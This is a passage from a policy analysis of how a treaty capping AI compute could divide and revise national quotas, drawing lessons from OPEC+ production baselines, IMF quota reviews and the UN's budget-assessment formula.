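The same formula shows that shares usually go out of date slowly as economies grow. If C's economy grows 5% a year and A's grows 2%, the ratio of C's economy to A's takes more than three years to rise by a tenth and about 24 years to double. Reviewing shares every few months would reopen the dispute before there was any new evidence to settle it. This would be a particular problem if members relied on national statistics, which can be several years old by the time they are used, as with UN dues. AI could make shares go out of date faster.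 In Plan A's example, America's economy grows 150% a year and China's grows 100%, so the ratio of America's economy to China's doubles in about three years.

An algorithmic advance changes countries' relative shares of compute if one country keeps it to itself. Suppose A, B and C have quotas of 50, 30 and 20 units, and A's researchers secretly triple their efficiency. A's 50 units are now equivalent to 150, so its share of total effective compute rises from 50% to 75% without any new chips. B could reasonably ask for a larger quota or for access to the method.

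*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025. Progress common to developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. But some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others, mainly with smaller models. At the frontier, training compute accounted for 80–90% of performance.

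If a treaty held compute fixed, a lead in secret algorithms would matter much more to the balance between leading states than that last result might suggest. The compute behind the top-scoring models grew almost 5,000-fold over the period, which was enough to outweigh any difference in technique.

A technical body would also struggle to correct the shares for such a lead. Mertens and colleagues report that efficiency varied 41-fold between the better and worse models of the same developers, so a single efficiency figure for a whole country would be little more than a guess. Even a published algorithm could favour A over C if it worked better at larger scales.

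Plan A proposes keeping almost all AI research open. That would spread gains among the members and keep their quota shares meaningful, but it would probably raise everyone's effective compute faster, so the cap would need review more often. Restricting research would probably make those reviews less frequent, but it would give a country that makes a discovery anyway a strong reason to hide it.

### What each unit rewards

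Better chips weaken a quota only if it is set in a unit that doesn't reflect the improvement. In the leading systems that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* examined, performance per chip grew by a factor of 1.6 a year and performance per watt by a factor of 1.34. The table uses those rates and leaves out better algorithms, which would weaken the quota in every row equally.

| Unit of the quota | Yearly growth in computing power allowed | What the unit rewards |
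|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.6 times | The most powerful chips |
| Electric power | 1.34 times | Energy-efficient chips and cooling |
| H100-equivalents | None on paper | Chips that do better in use than their specifications suggest |
| FLOP performed in a year | None | Efficient software, and keeping spare chips idle |

A quota that fixes the number of chips would allow about four times as much computing power after three years. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, a chip count would have missed about a third of the increase in computing power shipped in Google's chips. Broadcom's shipments of them rose about 65% to roughly 800,000, while their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI.

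A quota measured in electric power goes out of date more slowly, and outsiders can estimate a data centre's power use without entering the building. But such a quota would favour countries that can make or buy the most efficient chips. If country A had access to them and country B didn't, equal allowances of electricity would give A more computing power, and the gap could widen every year.

A limit on FLOP performed would come closest to measuring what countries do with their chips. But inspectors would need reliable records from every data centre, and a state could build up a large stock of idle chips while staying within its limit, then start using them as soon as it left the agreement.

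H100-equivalents avoid most of these problems, though the unit will need maintenance. By January 2026 the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The H100 can remain the reference chip after it stops being popular, but fewer laboratories will have one to test new chips against. The conversion also relies on 8-bit arithmetic. Since 2019, AI training has moved from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers and partly to 8-bit ones, and another move would make the official ratings less accurate.

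The count would have to come from declarations and inspections. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that companies mostly don't disclose exact chip sales, so the public figures are estimates, often with significant uncertainty. Electricity use could serve as a check. The 15 million H100-equivalents in The Decoder's report needed more than 10 gigawatts, or roughly 0.7 gigawatts per million. A country that declared a million H100-equivalents but drew two gigawatts would have to explain the difference.

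### Frequent revision and long investments

Revising a hardware cap every few months would be very disruptive. xAI's Colossus, the leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware. A large data centre often takes a year or more to plan and build, and at *g* = 6 the members would revise the cap five times before a two-year project opened. To hold effective compute constant by cutting hardware alone, they would have to switch off five-sixths of their chips in the first year. Governments seem very unlikely to agree to that.

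A training threshold can be lowered much faster than a hardware cap, because the chips can still run existing models. It makes sense to change the threshold often and the hardware cap slowly, with enough notice for companies to plan. More efficient inference would still make a fixed stock of chips more useful each year, and the members would have to decide how much of that increase they could accept.

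The members could also agree in advance on a falling threshold and negotiate only when the forecast proved wrong. If the schedule assumed a sixfold yearly gain and the true gain was sixteenfold, the threshold would be twice as loose as intended after eight and a half months, compared with three months for a fixed threshold. If the true gain was only threefold, the threshold would be twice as strict as intended after a year and would have blocked training runs that the members had meant to allow.

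Sudden accelerations are harder to plan for. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method usually detected a doubling in the pace of AI progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where nothing had changed. That is accurate enough to justify an extra meeting of experts, but an automatic quota cut based on the same signal would too often stop lawful training runs for no reason.

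## What do fixed shares protect, and when do they drive members out?

Members could agree on their shares of the cap once and keep them fixed, even if they often revised the training threshold. The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) did something similar when it let its members' quotas lag behind what they could produce. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) left in May 2026 after years of complaining that its quota was too low.

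### The case for leaving shares alone

A company planning a data centre needs to know whether its country's quota will have room for it. If country A's share might fall from 50% to 40% at the next review, companies there may decide not to build. Fixed shares remove that risk, although the members could still lower the cap.

Fixed shares also give governments less to fight about. If a majority can change the shares, it can overturn any division. If A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units, B and C could outvote A and change the shares to 30, 40 and 30. A could then offer C 40 units, keep 45 and leave B with 15. B's best reply might be to offer A 55 units and leave C with none. Two members gain from each new proposal, so the bargaining could continue indefinitely.

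The third argument for fixed shares is that a state can't enlarge its quota by building more. B gets 30% whatever it builds. A rule that gave bigger quotas to states with bigger computing industries would encourage the expansion that the agreement was meant to limit.

### Why the division becomes harder to defend

Permanent shares turn one year's distribution of compute into a legal entitlement. If the US and China divided a cap in proportion to their existing supercomputers, the US would keep its 83% however much China's economy grew. American companies built that lead when no treaty limited them. A country that industrialised later would never have the same opportunity, so its hospitals and businesses might have to rent compute from the countries that built theirs earlier.

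The leading state may refuse to sign without a fixed share, but that reflects its bargaining power only in the year of signing. As other states grow stronger, they have less reason to accept terms set when they were weaker.

A state does better inside the agreement as long as

*Q* + *M* ≥ *O* − *P*,

where *Q* is its quota, *M* is the value of the other benefits of membership, *O* is its outside option and *P* is the penalty for leaving. The benefits might include the right to inspect a rival's data centres, and the penalty might be a ban on buying chips. Measuring all four in units of compute is artificial, but it allows them to be added.

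Suppose B has a quota of 30, other membership benefits worth 10, and a penalty of 5 for leaving. If its outside option is worth 35, B stays, because membership is worth 40 and leaving is worth 30. If the outside option rises to 50, leaving is worth 45 and B leaves. Five more units of quota would make B indifferent between staying and leaving.

Fixed shares are much easier to sustain under a rising cap. If B's outside option started at 35 and grew 5% a year, it would pass the critical value of 45 in just over five years. But if the cap also grew 5% a year, B's quota would grow with it, and B would stay for about 22 years with its share still at 30%.

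The same condition gives the smallest quota each state will accept, *O* − *P* − *M*. The table adds invented figures for A and C.

| State | Outside option | Penalty | Other benefits | Smallest acceptable quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 10 | 35 |
| C | 25 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

The three minimums add up to 90, so a cap of 100 is enough for everyone. Quotas of 45, 35 and 20 would keep all three states in, while B would leave under the original 50, 30 and 20. If B's outside option reached 65, its minimum would be 50 and the total would be 105. No division of 100 units would then meet all three minimums, and the members would have to raise the cap, make membership more valuable or make leaving less attractive.

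A heavier penalty keeps B in without taking anything from A, but it could also deter states from joining. A state that stays only because it fears the penalty may also look for ways to cheat.

Nobody can observe an outside option directly. B has a reason to exaggerate its own, and A has a reason to dismiss B's threat to leave as a bluff. The value of leaving also depends on how the others respond, since B gains much less if A then drops its own limits and outbuilds it.

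### How the UAE outgrew its oil quota

OPEC's members limit their oil production to support the price. Since 2016 they have coordinated with Russia and other producers as OPEC+, which produced nearly half of the world's oil in 2025, according to Business Today's *BT Explainer*.

OPEC+ usually calculates a country's production target by subtracting a percentage cut from a baseline. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* explains that when every country takes the same percentage cut, those with higher baselines get higher targets. With a 10% cut, a baseline of 4 million barrels a day gives a target of 3.6 million, and a baseline of 5 million gives 4.5 million. Countries that argue over baselines are therefore arguing over their shares of the group's production.

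One such dispute became public in 2021, when Saudi Arabia wanted to extend the pandemic production cuts. The UAE objected that its allocation ignored its rapidly growing capacity, according to Dourian's *The UAE Splits From OPEC*. The members settled the dispute, and the UAE kept investing. By April 2026 it could produce 4.85 million barrels a day but had a quota of 3.4 million, even after a modest increase to its baseline in late 2025. It had more spare capacity relative to its size than any other member, according to Energy Connects' *Beyond the quota*.

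The UAE's investment weakens the third argument for fixed shares. The UAE spent billions on capacity that its quota didn't allow it to use and that earned it no automatic increase. But that capacity greatly improved its prospects outside OPEC. Axios' *What's next for oil after the UAE's decision to quit OPEC* (2026) cites an HSBC estimate that the UAE could produce at least 4.5 million barrels a day within 18 months of the Strait of Hormuz reopening and production recovering. The Iran war had blocked the strait, the main route for Gulf oil. A state that expects to renegotiate or leave has a reason to build even when its share is officially fixed.

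### Rewarding capacity, and the ratchet problem

OPEC+ had already agreed on a remedy before the UAE left. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) reports that in November 2025 ministers decided to set the 2027 baselines by what each country could produce. For most members, an outside firm would estimate how much oil the country could produce within 90 days and then sustain for a year, allowing for planned maintenance. Countries could repeat the process every year to update their figures. The Saudi energy minister said the mechanism "rewards those who invest in their upstream", meaning exploration and production.

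That reward creates the ratchet problem. If present capacity or holdings determine future quotas, states expand now to get larger quotas later. Suppose A, B and C have capacities of 50, 30 and 20 units, and their next shares will follow capacity. If B alone adds 10 units, its share rises from 30% to about 36%. If A and C also expand by a third, all three return to their original shares, but each has paid for capacity it cannot use under the cap. Fishing states have tried something similar by giving themselves inflated mackerel quotas.

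The ratchet is stronger when states know in advance which period will count. Under the 2025 plan, Iran's capacity figure for 2027 would be its average production in August, September and October 2026. In a peaceful year, Iran could have pumped as much oil as possible for those three months and claimed that this was its normal output.

Fixed shares still encourage a rush to buy chips unless members choose a baseline date that has already passed. If negotiators announced that chip holdings at the end of the following year would determine permanent shares, every government that could afford more chips would order them at once.

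In emissions trading, governments that give away pollution allowances can base them on a fixed historical record or keep updating the record. Christoph Böhringer and Andreas Lange showed in 2005 that firms can still meet a fixed total at the lowest cost when allocations follow their past emissions, even though a firm that emits more this year gets more free allowances later. This holds if the firms trade in a closed market and the same updating rule applies to all of them.

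Suppose an allowance costs €20 and each tonne a firm emits this year earns it half an allowance next year. Ignoring interest, the real cost of emitting a tonne falls to €10, so every firm wants more allowances. The total can't grow, so firms bid up the price until it reaches €40. The real cost is then €20 again, and each firm emits as much as it would have without updating.

This result may not carry over to compute, because it depends on a market in which the price can rise enough to cancel the reward, and rival states may refuse to trade. If firms could buy allowances from outside the system at a set price, the price wouldn't rise and firms would emit more. Updating also causes waste if it rewards something the cap doesn't limit. A cap on chips, for instance, wouldn't stop states from building empty data centres and power stations to support a claim to more chips.

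### What happened when outsiders measured capacity

The first assessment led to new disputes. DeGolyer and MacNaughton, an American consultancy, put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day. Iraq's quota is 4.431 million, and it wants the group to recognise a capacity of about 6 million, according to UA.News' *Kazakhstan asks OPEC+ to raise its oil capacity assessment*, though other reports give different figures for Iraq's claim. The International Energy Agency estimates Iraq's capacity at 4.87 million, which suggests that the consultants were about right and that Iraq's claim was a bargaining position.

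Russia, by contrast, produced 8.4 million barrels a day in October 2026 with a quota of almost 10 million, so a capacity estimate close to its current output would take away a large part of its allowance. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* quotes Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad Energy, who thinks every country with a shortfall can credibly call it temporary. Wars in the Gulf and Ukraine had damaged oil infrastructure, so the consultants had to estimate what countries could produce without that damage.

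A year after OPEC+ approved the new system, it had not changed any member's quota. On 29 November 2026 the ministers endorsed the assessments as a reference for the 2027 baselines but allowed further talks with the consultants until the end of March. They put off the decision on output levels until June 2027 (Hürriyet Daily News, *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns*). Delegates said existing targets would stay in place for the first quarter (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026, *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*).

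Iraq's next move shows how hard it is to judge a threat to leave. A senior Iraqi official said that Iraq asked Saudi Arabia for a higher quota after the meeting and the Saudis refused, according to The Korea Times' *Iraq considers suspending OPEC membership amid capacity clash, sources say* (2026). The official added that Iraq was leaning towards suspending its membership. Iraq's oil ministry denied this within hours and called its objection "purely technical", as Khaleej Times' *Iraq denies intention to suspend OPEC membership, dispute with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports. Iraqi officials disagree about whether OPEC's influence and support for prices are worth the lost production.

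Outsiders can also make leaving more attractive. Ya Libnan's *Iraq considering suspending OPEC membership* (2026) relays Reuters reporting that American officials had encouraged Iraq's prime minister to consider leaving OPEC while US oil companies were planning new investments in Iraq. Iraq's oil ministry denied that any country had put pressure on it. A chip-producing country outside a compute agreement could similarly encourage members to leave by offering to supply chips to any that did.

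A dissatisfied member can stay and break its quota instead of leaving. Kazakhstan also considers its capacity assessment too low. It produced about 8% more than its quota in October 2026, having started production at a $48 billion oil project the year before. Iraq and Kazakhstan had persistently struggled to make up for earlier overproduction, according to S&P Global's *OPEC retains 3.6 mil b/d of group-wide cuts through 2026* (2025). Full membership therefore doesn't show that the quotas still limit every member.

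### Did quotas cause the exits?

Quotas explain some of the four recent departures from OPEC better than others. Qatar, which left in 2019, was a small oil producer, so its quota was probably a minor concern. Ecuador followed in 2020. Angola left at the start of 2024 after OPEC gave it a lower target than it had requested. It objected to a revision, so fixing shares at an earlier, more generous level might have kept it in. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol when it was set to miss its emissions target, and its departure also had more to do with a demanding limit than with an outdated share.

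The UAE's exit looks like the clearest example of an outdated quota driving a member away, but the UAE had other motives too. It began studying whether to leave around 2019, before the public dispute over its baseline, according to CFR's *Why the UAE Walked Out on OPEC and What It Means*. It had fallen out with Saudi Arabia over Sudan and Yemen, and the two were competing to be the region's centre for finance and trade. Drilling Contractor's *UAE announces withdrawal from OPEC* quotes Simon Flowers of the consultancy Wood Mackenzie as saying that the quota dispute "reflects deeper political fractures". The law firm Foley & Lardner adds that Iran, another OPEC member, had just disrupted the UAE's exports.

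The timing supports this political explanation. The UAE left eight months before the capacity-based baselines were due to take effect, although it stood to gain more from them than almost any other member. It may have doubted that the reform would happen on time, which would have been reasonable given the delay in November.

Politics and war don't explain why the UAE was the only Gulf member to go, however. The conflict also forced Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Iraq to cut production, and all three stayed. The UAE's quota covered only 70% of its capacity, whereas Iraq's covers about 90% of the consultants' figure. (If Iraq is right about its own capacity, it covers 74%, which would make its threat to leave more believable.)

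Most plausibly, the quota gave the UAE a lasting reason to leave, and the war made 2026 a good time to do it. New capacity meant the UAE could earn more outside the group, and the war had made membership alongside Iran less valuable. Leaving would also hurt the UAE less than before. Its energy minister told CNBC that the exit would have little effect on prices because the world was short of oil, and Flowers thinks the UAE could withstand low prices for a while better than its peers. A somewhat larger quota might not have outweighed all three changes. One departure isn't enough to show how much each of them mattered.

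### How leaving a compute agreement would differ

OPEC limits production but not capacity, so the UAE could legally prepare to leave by adding capacity while it was still a member. A quota on the FLOP a state performs each year would allow similar preparation, but a quota on hardware would force a state to obtain most of its extra chips after leaving. That would take time and might depend on sellers in countries that had stayed. This is a strong argument for limiting chips rather than their use, though it is much weaker for a state that can make its own chips.

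An exit from a compute agreement could also spread more easily than one has in OPEC. The UAE had about 14% of OPEC's capacity, and its departure left Saudi Arabia to do more of the work of stabilising prices, according to Steptoe's *The UAE Walks Away from OPEC*. No other member had followed by the end of November. In a compute agreement, much of the value of membership would come from the limits on military rivals. Suppose B's departure cut A's benefits beyond its quota from 15 units to 3. With its original quota of 50, A would get 53 from staying and 55 from leaving, so it would leave too.

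*After UAE Departure, What's Next for OPEC?*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, notes that countries that leave OPEC sometimes come back. A state that left a compute agreement and returned five years later might bring far more chips and ask for a baseline to match. The remaining members could refuse and leave those chips outside the cap, or accept and show everyone else that leaving is a way to get a larger quota.

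## Why do IMF quota reviews so rarely shift shares?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, must review its members' quotas at least every five years. OPEC+ is still trying to set up a regular procedure for updating its baselines, but the IMF has had one for decades, along with a formula for what each member's share should be. Yet IMF members have not agreed on a realignment of shares since 2010. China now produces over 18% of the world's GDP but has about 6% of the votes, according to *A Challenging Imperative* (Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques, 2025).

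### What an IMF quota does

A quota sets how much money a member must contribute to the IMF, largely determines the member's votes, and guides how much it may borrow. The IMF also issues special drawing rights (SDRs), a reserve asset that serves as its unit of account, to members in proportion to their quotas.

Ethiopia has a quota of 300.7 million SDRs, or 0.06% of the total, according to *IMF Gives Ethiopia and Other Members Until November to Approve 50% Quota Increase* (Yaregal, 2026). It has 4,459 votes, or 0.09% of the total. About 3,007 of these come from its quota, since members get one vote per 100,000 SDRs. The other 1,452 are "basic votes", which every member receives in equal number. Basic votes make up only 5.5% of all votes, so they help small countries a little without changing who controls the Fund.

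IMF members can fulfil their duty to review quotas without changing them. The IMF's founding treaty requires its Board of Governors, on which every member has a seat, to hold a general review at least every five years. The Board proposes an adjustment only "if it deems it appropriate", a phrase the IMF (2026) repeats in its latest principles for quota reform.

### A formula that guides but doesn't bind

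Members agreed on the current formula in 2008. Hirschel-Burns and Zucker-Marques, in *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, give it as

*CQS* = (0.5 *GDP* + 0.3 *openness* + 0.15 *variability* + 0.05 *reserves*)<sup>0.95</sup>

where *CQS* is a member's calculated quota share. Each variable is the member's share of the world total:

- GDP is a three-year average, with 60% of the weight on GDP at market exchange rates and 40% on GDP at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in local prices.
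- Openness is a five-year average of the money a country receives from abroad and pays abroad, leaving out purely financial transactions.
- Variability measures how far a country's foreign receipts and capital flows have swung around their trend over 13 years, as a sign that it might need a loan.
- Reserves are a 12-month average of the foreign assets that the government and central bank hold.

Suppose a country has 10% of world GDP, 8% of openness, 6% of variability and 20% of reserves. The sum in brackets is 5 + 2.4 + 0.9 + 1, or 9.3%. The exponent of 0.95, called the compression factor, then narrows the gaps between large and small members. If one country's sum is 20 times another's, its calculated share is only about 17 times as large. A final step scales the results to add up to 100%.

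The shares calculated by the formula are only a starting point for negotiation. A change in quotas needs 85% of the votes on the Board of Governors. The IMF's principles also let members take account of "other considerations", so a government that dislikes its calculated share can propose other factors to consider.

The choice of variables is contentious. Colodenco and her co-authors argue that the openness variable counts some cross-border flows twice, which favours advanced economies, and that market exchange rates understate the size of poorer economies. Members haven't settled whether the 2008 formula still meets their own standards of simplicity, transparency and broad acceptability, and they have agreed to work on a new one. Adopting it would also take 85% of the votes.

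### Why a realignment usually comes with an increase

Members usually apply the formula to newly created quotas and don't redistribute existing ones, so they can change the shares without asking any government to accept a smaller quota. But if every quota rises by the same percentage, the shares don't change.

Suppose members A, B and C have quotas of 50, 30 and 20 units, and an updated formula gives them shares of 40%, 35% and 25%. They decide to create 50 new units.

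| How members divide the 50 new units | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to existing quotas | 75 (50%) | 45 (30%) | 30 (20%) |
| Entirely by the formula | 70 (46.7%) | 47.5 (31.7%) | 32.5 (21.7%) |

Even when the formula governs all the new units, A's share moves only a third of the way from 50% to 40%. In general, if total quotas grow by a proportion *g*, a member's share moves from *s* towards its formula share *f* according to

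new share = *s* + (*f* − *s*) × *g* / (1 + *g*).

A 50% increase closes a third of the gap and a doubling closes half. With no increase, this method closes none of it.

### From the 14th review to the 16th

The Fund has held 16 general reviews since its creation in 1944, and nine of them raised quotas, by Colodenco and colleagues' count. The 2010 realignment, which came from the 14th review, took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress took about five years to approve it. In December 2015, IMF staff were still proposing to give members another six months to consent (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2015). The same proposal covered outstanding increases from the 11th review, held in the 1990s.

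The 15th review ended in 2020 without any increase. In the 16th, the Board of Governors approved a 50% rise for every member in December 2023, which would take total quotas from about 476 billion SDRs to about 715 billion. The vote wasn't unanimous, and it left out the reallocation of voting shares "that many countries had demanded", according to Central Banking's *IMF members approve 50% increase in quotas*. The Bretton Woods Project, a London-based group that monitors the Fund and the World Bank, says in its *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* that the agreement "departed from the IMF's quota formula altogether".

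The increase mainly changed where the Fund gets its money. It depends on a cut in the New Arrangements to Borrow, credit lines that some members provide on top of their quotas. Context.ph's *IMF executive board green lights proposal boosting member country quota contributions* explains that the Fund's total lending capacity would stay about the same.

Even this modest change hasn't taken effect on schedule. Members with 85% of quotas must consent to their own increases before any of the increases take effect. By the end of April 2025, 109 members with 70.22% of quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ* (2025). Six months later, 132 members had consented, but they had only 72.78% of quotas, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent under the 16th GRQ*. The US has about 17% of quotas, so the other members can't reach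 85% without it. Adding US consent to the October total would have been enough to pass the quota threshold.

The first deadline for consent was 15 November 2024. The Executive Board, the smaller body that runs the Fund day to day, has since extended it six months at a time, which IMF staff note needs only a simple majority. IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) reports the latest known extension, approved in May 2026, to 15 November 2026. Because extensions are much easier to pass than the increase, the offer can stay open for years while members keep their old quotas.

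The Trump administration says it supports the increase. Lawder of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Congress had left the increase out of a fiscal 2026 spending bill and that the administration had repeated its request "deep within an appendix" of the next budget. In October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was still seeking congressional approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*.

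The US would lose no voting share under a proportional increase, so fear of losing influence can't explain this delay. Congress must approve the increase, which involves public money, and few members have much to gain from making it a priority. A compute agreement could face similar delays if national legislatures had to approve every quota change, even one that all the governments supported.

### Who would gain and lose under the formula

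Any change in quotas needs 85% of the votes, and the US has 16.5%, so it can block a change alone. The euro area's members can do the same if they vote together. Colodenco and colleagues compare today's votes with those the 2008 formula would produce if members applied it to all quotas, old and new.

| Country | Share of votes now | Share under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.5% | 13.99% |
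| China | 6.08% | 13.84% |

Applying the formula in full would therefore end the American veto and bring China close to having one. Other countries' shares are also badly out of date. Japan has 6.14% of the votes and 3.5% of world GDP, though its formula share would differ from 3.5% because GDP makes up only half of the formula. Germany's quota is as large as those of all African countries combined. Emerging and developing economies have 40% of the votes but 60% of world GDP at purchasing power parity.

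But those countries don't all have the same interest in a realignment. Applying the current formula in full would reduce the voting power of sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Middle East and Central Asia, because their economies have grown slowly. Many of the poorest members would lose quota share. Raising the number of basic votes would help most developing countries but reduce China's share. A coalition for reform can therefore break up once its members see the figures, so a proposal can fail without a US veto.

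Colodenco and colleagues look for a formula that the main powers could accept. They require it to keep the US and the euro area above the 15% needed for a veto and China below it. One of their options gives 85% of the weight to GDP and 15% to variability, and lowers the compression factor to 0.903, which helps small economies more. The quota share of emerging and developing economies other than China would then rise from 32.04% to 36.2%. That may be the most these economies can get for now, but if a formula's designers first decide who must keep a veto, members can no longer use it to judge what a fair division would be.

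### The Diriyah principles and the 17th review

When members concluded the 16th review without realigning quota shares, they asked the Executive Board to develop possible approaches to realignment, including a new quota formula, by June 2025. They then postponed the task to spring 2026 and reduced it to a "set of principles to guide future discussions", as Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair statement analysis Spring Meetings 2025* (2025) notes. The International Monetary and Financial Committee (IMFC), a group of ministers and central bankers that advises the Board of Governors, endorsed the resulting Diriyah Guiding Principles in April 2026 as a guide for the 17th review.

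Under the principles, adjustments to shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and protect the shares of the poorest. Members should make these adjustments "in a regular and timely manner while avoiding excessive change" to any country's share, up or down, in a single review.

Neither "regular" nor "excessive" is defined numerically, and the pace of change would depend heavily on the numbers chosen. If members treated any change above one percentage point as excessive, China would need eight reviews to gain the 7.76 points between its present share of the votes and its formula share, or about 40 years at one review every five years. With a limit of two points, it would need four reviews, or about 20 years. Both estimates assume that the formula share stays the same.

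Some limit on how far shares can move in one review is sensible, since members can plan for gradual change and one unusual year in the data shouldn't greatly reduce a country's influence. But a maximum without a minimum favours whoever gains from delay, because a review that changes nothing always stays within the limit. States drafting a compute agreement could set both. For instance, they could require each review to close at least a fifth of every gap between actual and formula shares, and cap any change in a state's share at three percentage points.

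The 17th review should end in 2028, so at least 18 years will have passed between agreed realignments. The gap may well be longer. The Bretton Woods Project says the 17th review can't conclude until Congress approves the 16th. China argued in October 2024 that work on the 17th needn't wait, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *IMFC chair's statement analysis Annual Meetings 2024* (2024). The G-24, a group of developing countries, asks for timely progress on both reviews in its statement *Intergovernmental Group of Twenty-Four on International Monetary Affairs and Development* (2026).

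Bessent's October statement makes a quick realignment look less likely. He said any future realignment should use a new formula, which members have yet to agree on. He also said the Fund "has sufficient resources to accomplish its mission". If other members agree that it needs no more money, there will be no new quotas to divide, and a realignment would have to reduce some members' existing quotas. The World Bank has a similar problem with its own shareholding. A document for its ministers in April 2026 reported too little support for issuing new shares, as was also the case in 2020.

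### Protecting incumbents or keeping the US inside?

Critics think reviews without a binding formula protect the countries that were strongest when members last set the shares. Colodenco and colleagues quote the economist Paulo Nogueira Batista, who wrote that "veto power is used to protect veto power". The gap between China's actual share and the share the formula gives it supports this view. So does the 85% rule, which lets the US block both a realignment and any new formula that would make one more likely.

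A more favourable interpretation is that the US would have left a Fund whose decisions it couldn't block, taking a large part of the Fund's money with it. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* points out that President Trump withdrew the US from 66 international bodies early in his second term but kept it in the IMF. The US has committed more than $180 billion to the Fund. If its departure would have severely weakened the IMF's ability to lend, other members may have been right to accept outdated shares.

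The veto probably made staying more attractive, but it wasn't the only reason to stay. GZERO Media describes changes at the Fund that pleased Washington, including less work on climate and gender and the appointment of Bessent's former chief of staff to its second-highest post. It also says the Fund is useful to the US for helping allies such as Argentina. No one can say whether the US would have left if it had lost only its veto.

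Keeping the US inside also didn't require freezing every share. By Colodenco and colleagues' figures, if members had divided all the new quotas in the 16th review by the formula, the US would have gone from 16.5% of the votes to about 15.7%, enough to keep its veto. China would have risen from about 6.1% to 8.7%. A second 50% increase on the same terms would have left the US at 15.1%. It would have fallen below 15% only after a third increase, at least a decade after the first, since reviews come every five years.

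American negotiators may have been thinking that far ahead, or may have opposed any gain for China. Congress might also have approved a plain increase but rejected one that realigned shares. Still, a partial realignment that left the veto intact was arithmetically possible, and members didn't agree to one. The need to keep the largest contributor is a good reason to realign shares gradually, but a weaker reason to leave them unchanged.

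### An IMF quota is also a bill

An IMF quota gives a member votes and access to loans, but the member has to pay for it. Under the 16th review, Ethiopia would have to contribute about another 150 million SDRs. This cost discourages governments from demanding the largest possible share. A compute quota would be a permission, so unless members charged for quotas, every state would want a larger one, if only to keep in reserve.

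Quota payments also help explain why under-represented members stay. China has fewer votes than the formula would give it, but it also pays in less money. Its small IMF quota doesn't limit what it can produce at home or lend abroad. A compute quota would be more like the UAE's oil quota, because a state with too small a share would have to leave data centres unbuilt and might not wait 18 years for a realignment.

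Raising the total is also much safer for the IMF than for a compute agreement. The Fund's members can increase total quotas and give rising economies more of the increase without shrinking anyone else's quota, and the main costs are financial. A compute agreement that did the same would loosen the cap it exists to enforce. Its members might even need to lower the cap as algorithms improved. Suppose the cap fell from 100 units to 80 while the shares of A, B and C changed from 50%, 30% and 20% to 40%, 35% and 25%. A's quota would fall from 50 units to 32. B's would fall from 30 to 28 and C's would stay at 20, even though both countries' shares had risen.

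## Can a formula update shares without a new negotiation?

The IMF's formula only guides its members, but the United Nations uses a formula to set shares. Every three years, the UN recalculates how much of its regular budget each of its 193 members must pay. At the start of 2025, China's share rose from 15.254% to 20.004% and Japan's fell from 8.033% to 6.930%, with both new figures taken directly from the calculation. Indexed compute quotas could work in a similar way, but a large difference is that states would want a bigger share of a compute cap, whereas they want to pay less of the UN budget.

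### How the UN calculates a share

The Committee on Contributions, a technical body of 18 members, prepares the figures, and the General Assembly adopts them. They have used the same method since the scale for 2001–2003. The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) sets out the steps:

1. **National income.** Statisticians convert each country's gross national income into dollars, normally at market exchange rates. They average it over three years and, separately, over six. For the 2025–2027 scale the periods were 2020–2022 and 2017–2022.
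2. **Debt relief.** Countries below the World Bank's high-income line deduct 12.5% of their foreign debt from each year's income, on the assumption that they repay it over eight years.
3. **Low-income relief.** If a country's income per head is below the world average, its share falls by 80% of the percentage gap. With a world average of $5,000 and a national figure of $1,000, the gap is 80% and the reduction is 64%. Countries above the average, except the US, make up the difference in proportion to their incomes.
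4. **Floor.** Every member pays at least 0.001%, which came to $31,509 in 2024.
5. **Ceiling for the least developed countries.** None of them pays more than 0.01%. Bangladesh, with 0.460% of world income, benefits most.
6. **Overall ceiling.** No member pays more than 22%. Only the US reaches this limit, and other members cover the excess.

The statisticians follow these steps once for each period, and a country's final share is the average of the two results. The table shows the calculation for four countries.

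| | US | China | Japan | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share paid, 2022–2024 | 22.000% | 15.254% | 8.033% | 1.044% |
| New share of world income | 24.976% | 18.448% | 5.500% | 3.153% |
| After debt relief | 25.283% | 18.354% | 5.568% | 3.112% |
| After low-income relief | 25.283% | 19.319% | 6.595% | 1.052% |
| Share paid, 2025–2027 | 22.000% | 20.004% | 6.930% | 1.106% |

Paying for low-income relief raised Japan's share by 18% but China's by only 5%, although every country with above-average income per head except the US pays at the same rate. This is probably because China's income per head was above the world average in 2020–2022 but below it over the longer period, so China counted as a richer country in one half of the calculation and a poorer one in the other.

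### What seven-year-old data would mean for compute

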